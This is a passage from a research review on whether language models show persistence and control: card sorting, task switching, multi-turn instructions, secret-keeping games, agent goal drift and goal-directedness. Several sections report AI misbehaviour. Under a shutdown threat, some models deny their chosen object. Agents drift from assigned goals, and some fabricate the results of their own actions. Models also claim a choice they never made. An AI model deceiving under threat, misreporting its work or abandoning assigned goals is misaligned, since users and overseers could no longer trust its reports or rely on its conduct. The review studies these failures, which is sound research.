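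The prompts did change, but a faulty example in the preprint's instructions cannot explain perseverative error rates of 31 to 50 percent. The instructions included a worked example for each rule, and the one for number wrongly matched two yellow triangles to four green triangles, which is a match by shape. In the color example, the correct option also had the same shape as the card, so all three examples fit a rule of sorting by shape. But a model that always sorted by shape would make perseverative errors on only about one card in six, because shape was the previous rule in only one of the test's six stretches.

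A change in scoring is more likely. A model choosing at random among the four options would pick the previous rule's option on about a fifth of the cards. The published rates are half that or less, and models that had learned nothing would be unlikely to avoid the old rule so well. The rates would make sense if the researchers had counted an error as perseverative only when the model had clearly learned the earlier rule. That would also fit the published paper's explanation that models made few such errors because they failed to learn the rules. However, neither methods section describes such a change, so the two versions together show that accuracy was low but leave open how much these models perseverate.

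The finding that accuracy fell as the conversation went on also needs care. Both versions report it with identical correlations for all six models, even though their accuracy figures differ. The published paper probably carried this analysis over from the earlier runs.

### Models that sort as well as people

Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a 64-card version in which the rule changed after ten correct answers in a row, and counted how many of these runs each model completed. When the models read text descriptions of the cards and were told to reason in writing, they averaged 4.6 to 5.0 runs, compared with 4.7 for thirty healthy young adults. When the models had to answer directly, they averaged 0.3 to 0.5.

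Comparing the error counts resolves much of the conflict. Without written reasoning, the three models sorted 37 to 39 percent of cards correctly, near the top of the range in the study by de Langis and colleagues. With written reasoning, they sorted 84 to 87 percent correctly, compared with 85 percent for people. Counting completed runs exaggerates the contrast, because a model that sorts four cards in ten correctly will almost never get ten right in a row.

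| Study | Models (text cards) | Written reasoning | Models' result | People's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | Six open-weight models from 2024 | No | 12–32% correct, up to 52% with strategy | 77% |
| Hao and colleagues | Three commercial models from 2024 | No | 37–39% correct | 85% |
| Hao and colleagues | The same three | Yes | 84–87% correct | 85% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | Ten models, mostly from 2025 | Yes | Eight scored 0.76–0.85 out of 1, two scored 0.23 and 0.30 | 0.82 |

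Written reasoning explains most of the difference for these commercial models, but it did little for the small models that de Langis and colleagues tested. It therefore seems to help only models that can already reason fairly well. Written reasoning also does more than remind a model which rule it is using. The human-style prompt in that study made models name their current rule with every answer, and they still performed at about chance.

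The wording of the prompt also affected performance. Hao and colleagues told the models that the rule would never combine two features. Without that sentence, Gemini's average fell from 4.8 completed runs to 2.6, while Claude's fell only from 5.0 to 4.7.

The test is famous, so the models might have memorized how to do it. To check, Hao and colleagues disguised the test as a task of classifying alien planetary systems by orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. The results were much the same, which is decent evidence that the models' ability transfers to new wording, but not that it transfers to a new kind of task.

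Hao and colleagues also asked the models to role-play patients with damaged executive functions. When Claude acted out poor inhibition, it completed 1.5 runs instead of 5.0. The researchers suggest that models may therefore have a cognitive architecture for set-shifting similar to the brain's. Prompt-following explains this result at least as well, because a model trained on descriptions of such patients can imitate their mistakes on request.

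Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten newer models, all with written reasoning, and scored them on how quickly they found each rule. Eight scored close to the human average when the cards were presented as text. Only GPT-5, two Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4 remained close to it when the cards were presented as pictures. The prompt told the models to stick with a feature until they were wrong, so part of the strategy came from the instructions.

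This study also measured the two kinds of error separately, and some of the weaker models failed in opposite ways. On a harder text version that added background color as a fourth possible rule, GLM-4.5V never lost a rule once it had learned it. But when feedback had eliminated at least one rule, GLM-4.5V chose an eliminated one 68 percent of the time, which is close to pure perseveration. On the easier version, GLM-4.6V chose an eliminated rule 12 percent of the time, but made errors on 30 percent of the turns after it had learned a rule. Each model's figures come from three runs, and GLM-4.6V's results varied widely, so these error patterns may not be stable traits of the models.

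Automatic notes listing the last few choices and their feedback seemed to help on the harder picture version, although the improvement just missed statistical significance (p = .052). The whole history was already in the context window, so if the effect is real, some models have trouble picking out the relevant part, and a harness could pick it out for them.

Card sorting is therefore good evidence that strong reasoning models can update on feedback in a short game when they know the possible rules. It is weaker evidence about tasks where the possible rules are not listed. The agents in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026), whose tools silently stop working, are closer to this second situation.

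### Switching on instruction

When a user announces a new task, the earlier task should no longer affect the model's answers. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, tested whether it does. They gave each model a conversation of six exchanges on one task, with the correct answers filled in, followed by a question from a different task. They then compared the model's accuracy on that question with and without the conversation.

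After the models summarized six news articles, their accuracy on abstract algebra questions fell by 8 percent for GPT-4, 10 percent for GPT-3.5, 19 percent for a small Llama 2 model and 23 percent for a small Mistral model. The uncertainty was large, and for GPT-3.5 it exceeded the drop. Other switches did no harm or even helped. Mistral did 12 percent better at algebra after classifying film reviews. When the models classified reviews last, accuracy barely changed, and the largest loss after any earlier task was 5 percent. The difference between the two tasks correlated only weakly with the change in accuracy.

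These models are now several generations old. Haznitrama and colleagues reran two of the switches on their ten models, and most of the models answered more than 90 percent of the questions correctly after the switch. The researchers did not measure accuracy without the earlier task, so it is unclear whether that task lowered accuracy. Accuracy after the switch was only weakly correlated with card-sorting scores (r = .24). Switching when instructed and switching in response to feedback may be separate abilities in models, but a sample of ten is too small to tell.

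Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, extended the test to images and changed the baseline. They compared a model's score after a conversation about a different task with its score after an equally long conversation about the same task, and defined the switch cost as the percentage change from the same-task score. If a model scores 80 after examples of the same task and 60 after examples of another, the change is −25 percent.

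After three earlier exchanges, switching from text to images reduced the four models' performance by 16 to 40 percent, while switching from images to text reduced it by at most 6 percent. In the worst case, GPT-4.1-mini's performance fell 63 percent when it switched from multiple-choice mathematics to simple questions about pictures. Similarity between the two tasks' reasoning demands had no significant effect.

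The switch costs that Kawarada and colleagues report probably overstate the interference, because they include the loss of useful examples. Examples of the same task show a model what a good answer looks like, including how long it should be, and a model that has just seen mathematics questions lacks this guidance. The test that asks about pictures expects very short answers, so a model could identify the object correctly and still lose marks for its phrasing.

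### Whether models have a switch cost like people's

Switching tasks mainly slows people down, as in the task of alternately adding and subtracting 3. A language model has no natural equivalent of this slowdown, because it does about the same amount of computation for each token whether or not the task has just changed. Researchers have to look for effects of switching in the model's answers instead, and what they find depends largely on the baseline they choose.

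Experiments on people often avoid the baseline problem by mixing two tasks in one session and comparing trials that follow the same task with trials that follow the other one. The same design would work for models. For example, every conversation could contain three additions and three subtractions, and only the type of the last problem before the test question would vary. The conversations would be equally long and contain the same number of useful examples, so any remaining difference would come from the switch. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Kawarada and colleagues used this design, so their results do not show that models have a switch cost in the human sense.

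Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since a model can be less sure of an answer and still give it. Gupta and colleagues proposed one based on probabilities:

τ = average of log [ P(r\* | u) / P(r\* | u, h) ]

Here u is the new question, h is the earlier conversation, and r\* is the answer the model would give with no conversation before it. A positive τ means the conversation made the model less confident in that answer. But τ reflects any effect of the conversation, including good ones. For Llama on algebra questions, τ was by far the highest (31.5) after a conversation that was also about algebra, where there was no task switch.

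A more specific measure would be the probability the model gives to the answer that the old task calls for. Suppose a model has just added two numbers and must now subtract 3 from 7. If it gives 10 a higher probability than it would after a subtraction, the old task is interfering, much as the written word does in the Stroop task. For reasoning models, the length of the written reasoning might substitute for reaction time, although the flanker results suggest it may not track difficulty. Researchers could also look for signals inside the model before a switch.

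One common explanation of the switch cost in humans is that the mind takes time to replace one task setting with another, and that the old setting lingers. In a model, deleting the old task from the conversation would remove the cost entirely. A model with no switch cost might have excellent control, or no lasting task setting to replace.

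## Experiments on consistency across a conversation

People rarely give a chatbot a whole task in one message. They start with a rough request and add details as they think of them, so the model has to combine requirements from different points in the conversation. Unlike in the switching experiments, the task stays the same, but the right answer changes as the details arrive. A model with good control would keep following the early requirements and still revise its answer when a later requirement made that answer wrong.

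### Instructions given in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested models on benchmark questions split across several messages. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Given all of this in a single message, a model can easily work out that Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour and needs five hours. In the conversational version, the user first asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds one fact per message. A model that answers as soon as it knows the rate and the target will say three hours, and has to revise that answer when it learns about the melting.

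The researchers prepared 600 instructions of six kinds, including Python programming, database queries and summaries of documents. GPT-4o mini played the user and chose which piece of an instruction to reveal next. Fifteen models took part in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. A model could answer after every message, and the conversation ended as soon as an answer was correct, so models had more chances to succeed than with a single message. Even so, scores were 39 percent lower on average when the instruction came in pieces.

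Cutting up and rewording the instructions could have lost information. To check, the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, and scores stayed at 95 percent of the original level. They also tried repeating information during the conversation, with two models and four of the tasks:

| What the model receives | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
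| All the pieces as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, plus all earlier pieces again | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a final message with all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last condition, the final message contained everything in the list, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than it did with the list alone. The main difference was the earlier conversation, much of which the model wrote itself. Earlier text can therefore lower a model's score even when the model does not need to look back for any requirements. Losing track of requirements probably matters too, because restating them helped, although the final message also gave the model another attempt.

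Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and divided the drop in performance into a loss of best-case ability and a rise in unreliability. They measured best-case ability on an instruction as the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Giving the instruction in pieces lowered best-case ability by 16 percent and raised unreliability by 112 percent. In most cases, then, the models could still solve the problem, but whether they did varied greatly from run to run.

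This division understates the loss of ability. Four of the six tasks have right-or-wrong answers. On those, any model that succeeds in two to eight of its ten runs has a best-case score of 100 and an unreliability of 100, so a fall from ten successes to three would count entirely as unreliability.

Chance in picking tokens explains only part of the variation. When the researchers removed nearly all of that randomness, unreliability fell below 10 points for single messages but stayed at around 30 for conversations. Small differences in an early reply seem to grow, and models that go wrong seldom recover. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. This counts against persistence, because a requirement from the middle of the conversation is still in the text and still applies, but the model no longer follows it.

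Newer models do somewhat better. The same team tested models from GPT-5 onward and found that the drop had shrunk from 39 to 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20 percent. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the test on five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* and measured the drop in points out of 100. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16 and GPT-4o lost 19. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment, so the size of the drop depends on the set-up as well as the model.

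The problem also appears outside this benchmark. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a drop both with and without a search step that fetches relevant documents. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75 on the first question to 59 on the third. This may be because patients' follow-up questions are harder, an explanation that doesn't apply when a single question is split into parts.

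### Clinging to an earlier answer

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the drop to "contextual inertia", a tendency to stick to earlier reasoning after new information has made it wrong. A model with this problem might keep its three-hour calculation for Jay and only add a remark about melting. This is similar to perseveration, except that the model is repeating its own previous answer, which is still in its context window.

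Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how closely each final answer resembled the reply before it. The resemblance was usually strong, and about equally so for right and wrong answers, so the models seemed to reuse their reasoning regardless of its quality. GPT-4o also traced 70 to 90 percent of the wrong answers to earlier replies, and the rest to new mistakes in the final answer. But the researchers included only problems that the model usually solved when it had all the information at once, which makes new mistakes rarer.

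Li and colleagues tested the effect of earlier replies directly. They took finished conversations, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged," and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, a small gain compared with the average drop of about 19 points.

That average combines large gains and large losses. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the replacement turned 51 percent of failures into successes and 15 percent of successes into failures. It raised scores by 22 points on a task that involves calling software functions, but lowered them by 13 points on programming, where earlier drafts were probably useful. Some answers would have changed on any rerun, but in 40 selected conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, scores rose 36 points more with the replacement than with a plain rerun. Models' own replies therefore cause many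 failures, but perhaps fewer than the 70 to 90 percent that GPT-4o attributed to them.

Training can reduce the problem. Chen and colleagues trained four small open-weight models on math conversations with this reward:

R = V + αS

V is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. S measures how likely the untrained model would have been to write the same answer if it had received the whole instruction in one message, calculated as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The constant α keeps S from outweighing correctness. The reward therefore encourages the model to give the answer it would have given without the misleading conversation.

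For Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on math problems given in pieces rose from 64 to 86 percent. Ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers reached 80 percent, so most of that gain did not depend on S. Programming scores also improved by 4 to 18 points across the four models, which is some evidence of transfer because none of the training involved programming. The trained models also became more selective, as updating requires. Their final answers still resembled earlier replies that had led to correct answers, but resembled misleading ones less.

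Chen and colleagues also tested explicit corrections, in which the user gave a complete problem with some wrong values and then corrected them one by one. All four models did better on these problems than on problems given in pieces, even before training. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, scored 59 percent with corrections and 47 percent with pieces. Replacing a value in a complete problem may be easier for the models than detecting that a new fact invalidates an earlier answer.

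### Fading instructions, drifting personas and conflicts

Contextual inertia gives earlier text too much influence, but early instructions can also have too little. Developers usually put their instructions in a system prompt, a block of text before the conversation. Researchers noticed that chatbots followed these instructions less closely as the conversation went on. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) links this to "attention decay". At each step, a model divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it has read, so the system prompt's share tends to shrink as other text accumulates.

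The study's remedy, split-softmax, directly increases the share of attention that the system prompt receives. It raises a share of π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and reduces attention to everything else to compensate. With k at 0.5, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent. If this makes the model follow an instruction it had stopped following, the model still had access to the instruction but was giving more weight to later text. The lapse would still be evidence against persistence, because the model had stopped following the instruction although nobody had withdrawn it.

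Drift in a model's persona is harder to classify. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures it along a direction in the model's activations that tracks how close the model is to its default assistant role. The model's position along this direction depended more on the user's latest message than on its previous position. Technical questions and requests for limited, well-defined tasks kept the model close to the assistant role. It moved away when users revealed emotional distress, asked it to reflect on its own nature, or requested creative writing in a particular voice.

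The prompt-following explanation predicts strong dependence on the latest message. But a model that moves away from its default persona is not necessarily failing, because a user who asks for a story in a pirate's voice has asked for that change. Leaving a role despite clear instructions to stay in it would count against persistence.

A system prompt might require answers in English while the user asks for French. Developers intend the system prompt to take priority in such conflicts. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models and found that putting a requirement in the system prompt did not reliably give it priority, even when the conflict was only about formatting. The models tended strongly to follow certain kinds of requirement, whether these came from the system prompt or the user. A simple tendency to follow the latest instruction cannot explain this, since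 it would favor the user's request whatever it was about. A conflict between two fresh instructions tests how a model ranks them, which is closer to override than to persistence, so the result does not show that the models had lost the system prompt.

### Games that need a secret

In all these experiments, the relevant instruction is somewhere in the text. Games such as Twenty Questions and Hangman are different, because the host has to choose something and keep it secret. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of a number from 1 to 10, and it replies that it has thought of one. In an ordinary chat, the model's next reply depends on the conversation so far, which includes that claim but not the number itself.

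A model's activations could in principle favor a particular number before the model writes one down, but the text so far determines those activations. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that randomness enters only when the software picks a token. A model therefore cannot choose at random between 4 and 7, leave the choice unwritten, and still have it on the next turn. It can be consistent only if the conversation leads it to the same number every time, which is more like having a default answer than making a choice.

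*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a proof. Suppose the visible letters are C, A and a blank, and the player guesses T. If the secret word is CAT, the host has to reveal the T, and if it is CAR, the host has to say no. A model that sees only the conversation has the same input in both cases, so its probability of revealing the T is the same in both, and it cannot be reliably right in both. The proof assumes that the host could have chosen either word. It therefore rules out a free private choice, but it does not apply to a model that always picks CAT after the same opening.

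A single game may not reveal the problem. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated Bulls and Cows, in which the player tries to guess a five-digit number and the host says how many digits are correct and how many of those are in the right place. One simulated host had no number, but always gave an answer that fit its previous ones. Players needed an average of 5.92 guesses against this host, the same as against an honest one. To tell the two apart, researchers have to return to the same point in the game and ask different questions.

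Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, did this with numbers from 1 to 10. Every trial began with the same request to think of a number and the same scripted reply accepting it. The researchers then asked whether the number was 1, or 2, and so on, with 200 separate trials for each. If the model has exactly one number in mind and answers honestly, the probabilities of a "yes" must satisfy

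P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

This holds even if the model picks a different number in each trial, because exactly one question should get a "yes" whichever number it picks. For most of the 17 models, the sum was close to 0, meaning that they answered "no" for almost every number. Answering "no" to any one question would be right nine times out of ten, but one of the ten answers should be "yes".

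A sum of 1 does not prove that the model has chosen a number, because a model that said "yes" at random one time in ten would also score 1 with ten numbers. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.09 with ten numbers, mostly by saying "yes" to 7, a number that people also favor. Its sum was 2.18 with three numbers and 0.08 with twenty, so the good result for ten was probably a coincidence. Reasoning models did not pass reliably either, but because their reply was scripted, they had no chance to choose a number in their written reasoning.

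Huang and colleagues' version of Twenty Questions is weaker evidence. GPT-4o chose an object and answered up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. It contradicted itself in 86.5 percent of games. But when the researchers named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5 percent. Most of the contradictions therefore must have another cause, such as mistakes in the comparisons.

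### What private notes change

Baldelli and colleagues tested four open-weight reasoning models on Hangman and on a medical exercise in which the model plays a patient with a secret diagnosis. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked for the secret, and in the others they asked about five candidates that fit everything said so far, including the secret the model had revealed in the first copy. To pass, the model had to say "yes" to its secret and "no" to the rest, without having given the secret away earlier. The table shows the range of pass rates across the four models, with 50 games per model.

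| What the model had | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The visible conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| One of four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A private notepad, used when the model chose | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| A private notepad, updated every turn by a fixed procedure | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The existing memory systems did badly because they store and retrieve what people have said in the conversation, and the secret was never stated. The notepad was usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth as long as the saved reasoning. Some of the low scores in the diagnosis exercise had causes other than memory failure. Qwen3 32B, which scored 18 percent even with the regularly updated notepad, often revealed its diagnosis, and the researchers counted that as failing.

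Consistent play with a notepad is weak evidence of control, because the harness puts the secret back into the text at every turn. More interestingly, Qwen3 32B passed 92 percent of Hangman games when a fixed procedure updated the notepad, but only 12 percent when the model had to decide when to use it. Part of managing your own memory is realizing that you will need something later and writing it down. This model rarely did that successfully, though it may also have had trouble using the tool.

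Kocakir and Ugurdag note that newer Claude models retain earlier reasoning by default and that OpenAI lets developers choose to retain it, so these models could store a secret by writing it there. In November 2026 the researchers played five games of Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT's voice mode. In every game it claimed to have chosen a number and contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the player guessed that number, it said that only two digits were in the right place. At the end of four games it named a number that was inconsistent with most of its answers, and at the end of the other it said it had forgotten the number.

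Such failures should not count as evidence against persistence, because the model never made a commitment in the first place. They do support the prompt-following explanation of why a model says "I've chosen a number", which is that it has learned to say this when asked to choose one, whether or not it has done so.

*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would contradict a choice that remained in their context window. In its version of Twenty Questions, the model had to write its chosen object in a labeled field at every turn. After a few questions, the researchers copied the conversation and asked about a different object in each copy. With no threat in the prompt, none of the three models denied every object. When the researchers told the model in the system prompt that it would be shut down if it lost, Qwen3 235B denied them all in 42 percent of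 games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27 percent, while GPT-4o never did.

Marioriyad and colleagues call these denials deception, but their measure counts only the answers, so a model that switched to another object in each copy would get the same score as one that lied about its original choice. In either case, the model failed to override the threat's influence. Forgetting cannot explain this failure, because the rule to keep the object fixed was still in the prompt and the choice was still in the conversation.

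## Experiments on keeping a goal during long tasks

An agent on a long task may work for hours without a new instruction. Its context window fills mostly with text recording its own actions and their results, and some of that text may steer it toward something other than the goal. Researchers use the term "goal drift" for a gradual departure from the assigned goal. To measure it, they need a task in which each action clearly serves the goal or works against it.

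### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt assigned a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each quarter, the agent received new money and prices and used tools to buy and sell shares. No shares served both this goal and the competing goal of maximizing profit, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following.

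Messages pressured the agent to drift from its goal, but none told it to change that goal. Clients and staff complained by email about the fund's direction, and news articles described rivals doing better. After the agent had bought the wrong shares, other articles praised the change.

In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue the competing goal temporarily. For example, it had to maximize profit until the fund reached a certain size and then go back to minimizing emissions. Nobody announced the switch, so the agent had to notice when the fund passed the threshold. The temporary phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens.

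Arike and colleagues measured drift through action and through inaction:

D(action) = φ(baseline) − φ(test)

D(inaction) = ψ(test) − ψ(baseline)

Here φ is the fraction of the available money that the agent invested in stocks that served its assigned goal. ψ is the fraction of the final portfolio still in stocks bought for the temporary goal. The baseline is a run with no pressure and no temporary goal. If an agent invests 80 percent of its money in the right stocks in the baseline and 60 percent in the test, its drift through action is 0.2. The maximum is 1, and negative values count as 0.

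When the prompt only stated the goal, all four models (two versions each of Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o) drifted under 30 quarters of pressure. Drift through action was between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Most of this drift disappeared when the prompt also called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from how the models interpreted the prompt, since a fund manager told to maximize profit might reasonably conclude from a stream of worried emails that emissions matter too.

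The stricter prompt was less effective when agents had to switch back from a temporary goal. Drift increased with the length of the temporary phase, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not drift through action in any of 240 runs, and drifted only a little through inaction in the hardest conditions. The models were generally worse at selling old shares than at buying the right new ones. This is a partial failure to update, because the agent applied the new rule to new decisions but did not undo what it had done under the old rule.

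The researchers also tested whether the distance between the goal and the current step was enough to cause drift. They replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and most of the drift disappeared. Then they kept the users' messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, and drift increased with the number of these replies. They concluded that agents drift mainly because they imitate the pattern of their earlier behavior.

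The evidence that imitation causes drift is weaker than the evidence against distance as the cause. An agent that imitates random text cannot use the trading tools, so it gets the maximum drift score without adopting another goal. Most correlations between this kind of drift and drift in the original test were also not statistically significant.

### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B. None drifted under the original pressure, apart from minor fluctuations.

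The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted from its profit goal during the previous 30 quarters. The system prompt still stated that goal, but the transcript contained many decisions that went against it. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the profit goal.

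In another test, the models took over after GPT-4o mini had spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal and 10 more in which it should have gone back to the original one. Only GPT-5.1 consistently removed all the drift within 10 quarters. Most of the others put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they had inherited, although the prompt told them to use the whole budget, including existing holdings.

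These results weaken the case that the newer models showed persistence in the original test. A model that starts well can keep acting in line with its goal by repeating its own earlier decisions, which would look the same in that test as following the goal. When models continued from a transcript that had strayed from the goal, imitating the transcript and following the goal led to different actions, and several models imitated the transcript. But all the takeovers in the first test used the same GPT-4o mini run, so the exact rates could depend on that run.

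Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters without announcing it. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude continued with the old goal, while the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models switched. In a separate test, a user message contradicted the system prompt. Qwen3 usually followed the system prompt, even though it had drifted in other tests, while the Gemini models followed the user. Which of two conflicting instructions a model follows therefore does not reliably predict whether it will drift.

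Results were mixed in a simulated emergency room, where models were assigned to put insured patients first but pressured to go by medical need. The standard version of Gemini and the reasoning version of Claude drifted under pressure alone, although neither had in the trading test. Some models, including the Gemini models and GPT-5-mini, also retained more drift after a temporary goal ended than they had in trading. But when the models took over from an agent that had drifted under pressure, every newer model except Qwen3 largely recovered. Recovery may be easier in the emergency room because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio and doesn't require undoing old purchases.

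Other researchers leave the model unchanged and use an external system to track the goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes training a separate agent to monitor the work and steer it back when it drifts. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to collect a set number of valid items and often stopped early or submitted duplicates. Agents with a controller that tracked the remaining work completed 25 to 50 percent of one group of tasks, while those with standard controllers completed none. Such tools make agents more reliable, but the persistence comes from the harness around the model.

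### Carrying out a plan that the model already has

An agent can also fail at a long task without forgetting its goal, by making a mistake along the way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated this kind of failure by giving models the plan and the necessary knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. At each turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the right answers are 12 and then 7.

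Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of getting H steps right in a row is p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. The horizon at 50 percent success is the length at which this chance falls to one half:

p^H = 0.5

H × ln(p) = ln(0.5)

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99, this gives −0.6931 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. For p = 0.999, it gives −0.6931 / −0.0010005, or about 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point in step accuracy therefore makes the horizon ten times longer. A benchmark of short questions would barely register the improvement, which is the illusion in the paper's title. (Time horizons for software work, which measure tasks by how long they take people, are a different quantity.)

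In practice, step accuracy was not constant. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet without written reasoning, the best model in the main test, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. The formula gives that horizon for a model that gets each step right only about 95 percent of the time. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, but they had trouble keeping the total up to date, which resembles the weakness in updating seen in the n-back tests.

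To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. They checked whether the model updated the last total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an old error did not automatically count again. When all the earlier answers were right, several models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the researchers inserted more errors, which they call self-conditioning. Larger models also showed this effect.

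In self-conditioning, a model makes new mistakes after seeing old ones, whereas in the contextual inertia described by Chen and colleagues, it reuses a particular outdated answer. Self-conditioning makes sense for a system trained to continue text, because a record full of errors is likely to continue with more. It is also a failure of override, since the instructions for adding the next number never changed.

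Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove it. The Qwen3 models may have avoided it because reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right instead of continuing the text. Or they may have made little use of the earlier turns, since the software deleted their old reasoning after each turn and their new reasoning did not refer to their previous answers.

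Removing old turns from the context window also reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models, which supports the second explanation. If that explanation is right, these models avoided self-conditioning mostly by ignoring the record of earlier errors. That works when keeping a running total, but not when an agent has to remember which repairs it has already tried.

Written reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single reply. Even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers without it. Among models that used it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

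Adding numbers is far simpler than most work that agents do, so the researchers also looked for signs of self-conditioning in descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that between 20 and 48 percent of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled it. This estimate is rough because nobody changed the histories of those runs to test whether self-conditioning caused the failures.

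### Abilities that models have but do not use

A model may also do a step well on its own and carelessly within a larger task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has toward a given goal:

G = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

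In one task, a model had three to five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy, so it needed several to get a good estimate. The researchers separately asked the model to estimate the height of a single block. They used its errors on that task to calculate how tall a tower it could have built by measuring just as carefully. Suppose random choices give an average of 15 centimeters, full use of the model's ability would give 17, and the model builds 16.5. It has then gained 1.5 of a possible 2 centimeters over random choice, so G is 0.75. A model with little skill can still score 1 by using its full ability.

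Most of the models scored below 1, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers. The researchers found that the longer context did not explain the drop.

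The models ranked in a similar order across tasks, including one that tested whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. Encouraging them to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not close the gap.

The prompt-following explanation fits these results well. A request to estimate a height directly prompts a model to measure carefully, whereas a model asked to build a tower has to work out that careful measuring matters and then keep doing it. But the models may also have been following a different goal, because developers often train models to give short answers and finish quickly, which would discourage repeated measurements. Most of the eight models date from 2024, and the researchers excluded reasoning models because those models often made up the results of their own actions.

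### Whether errors are consistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome or by doing different things each time. They ran each model on the same question at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

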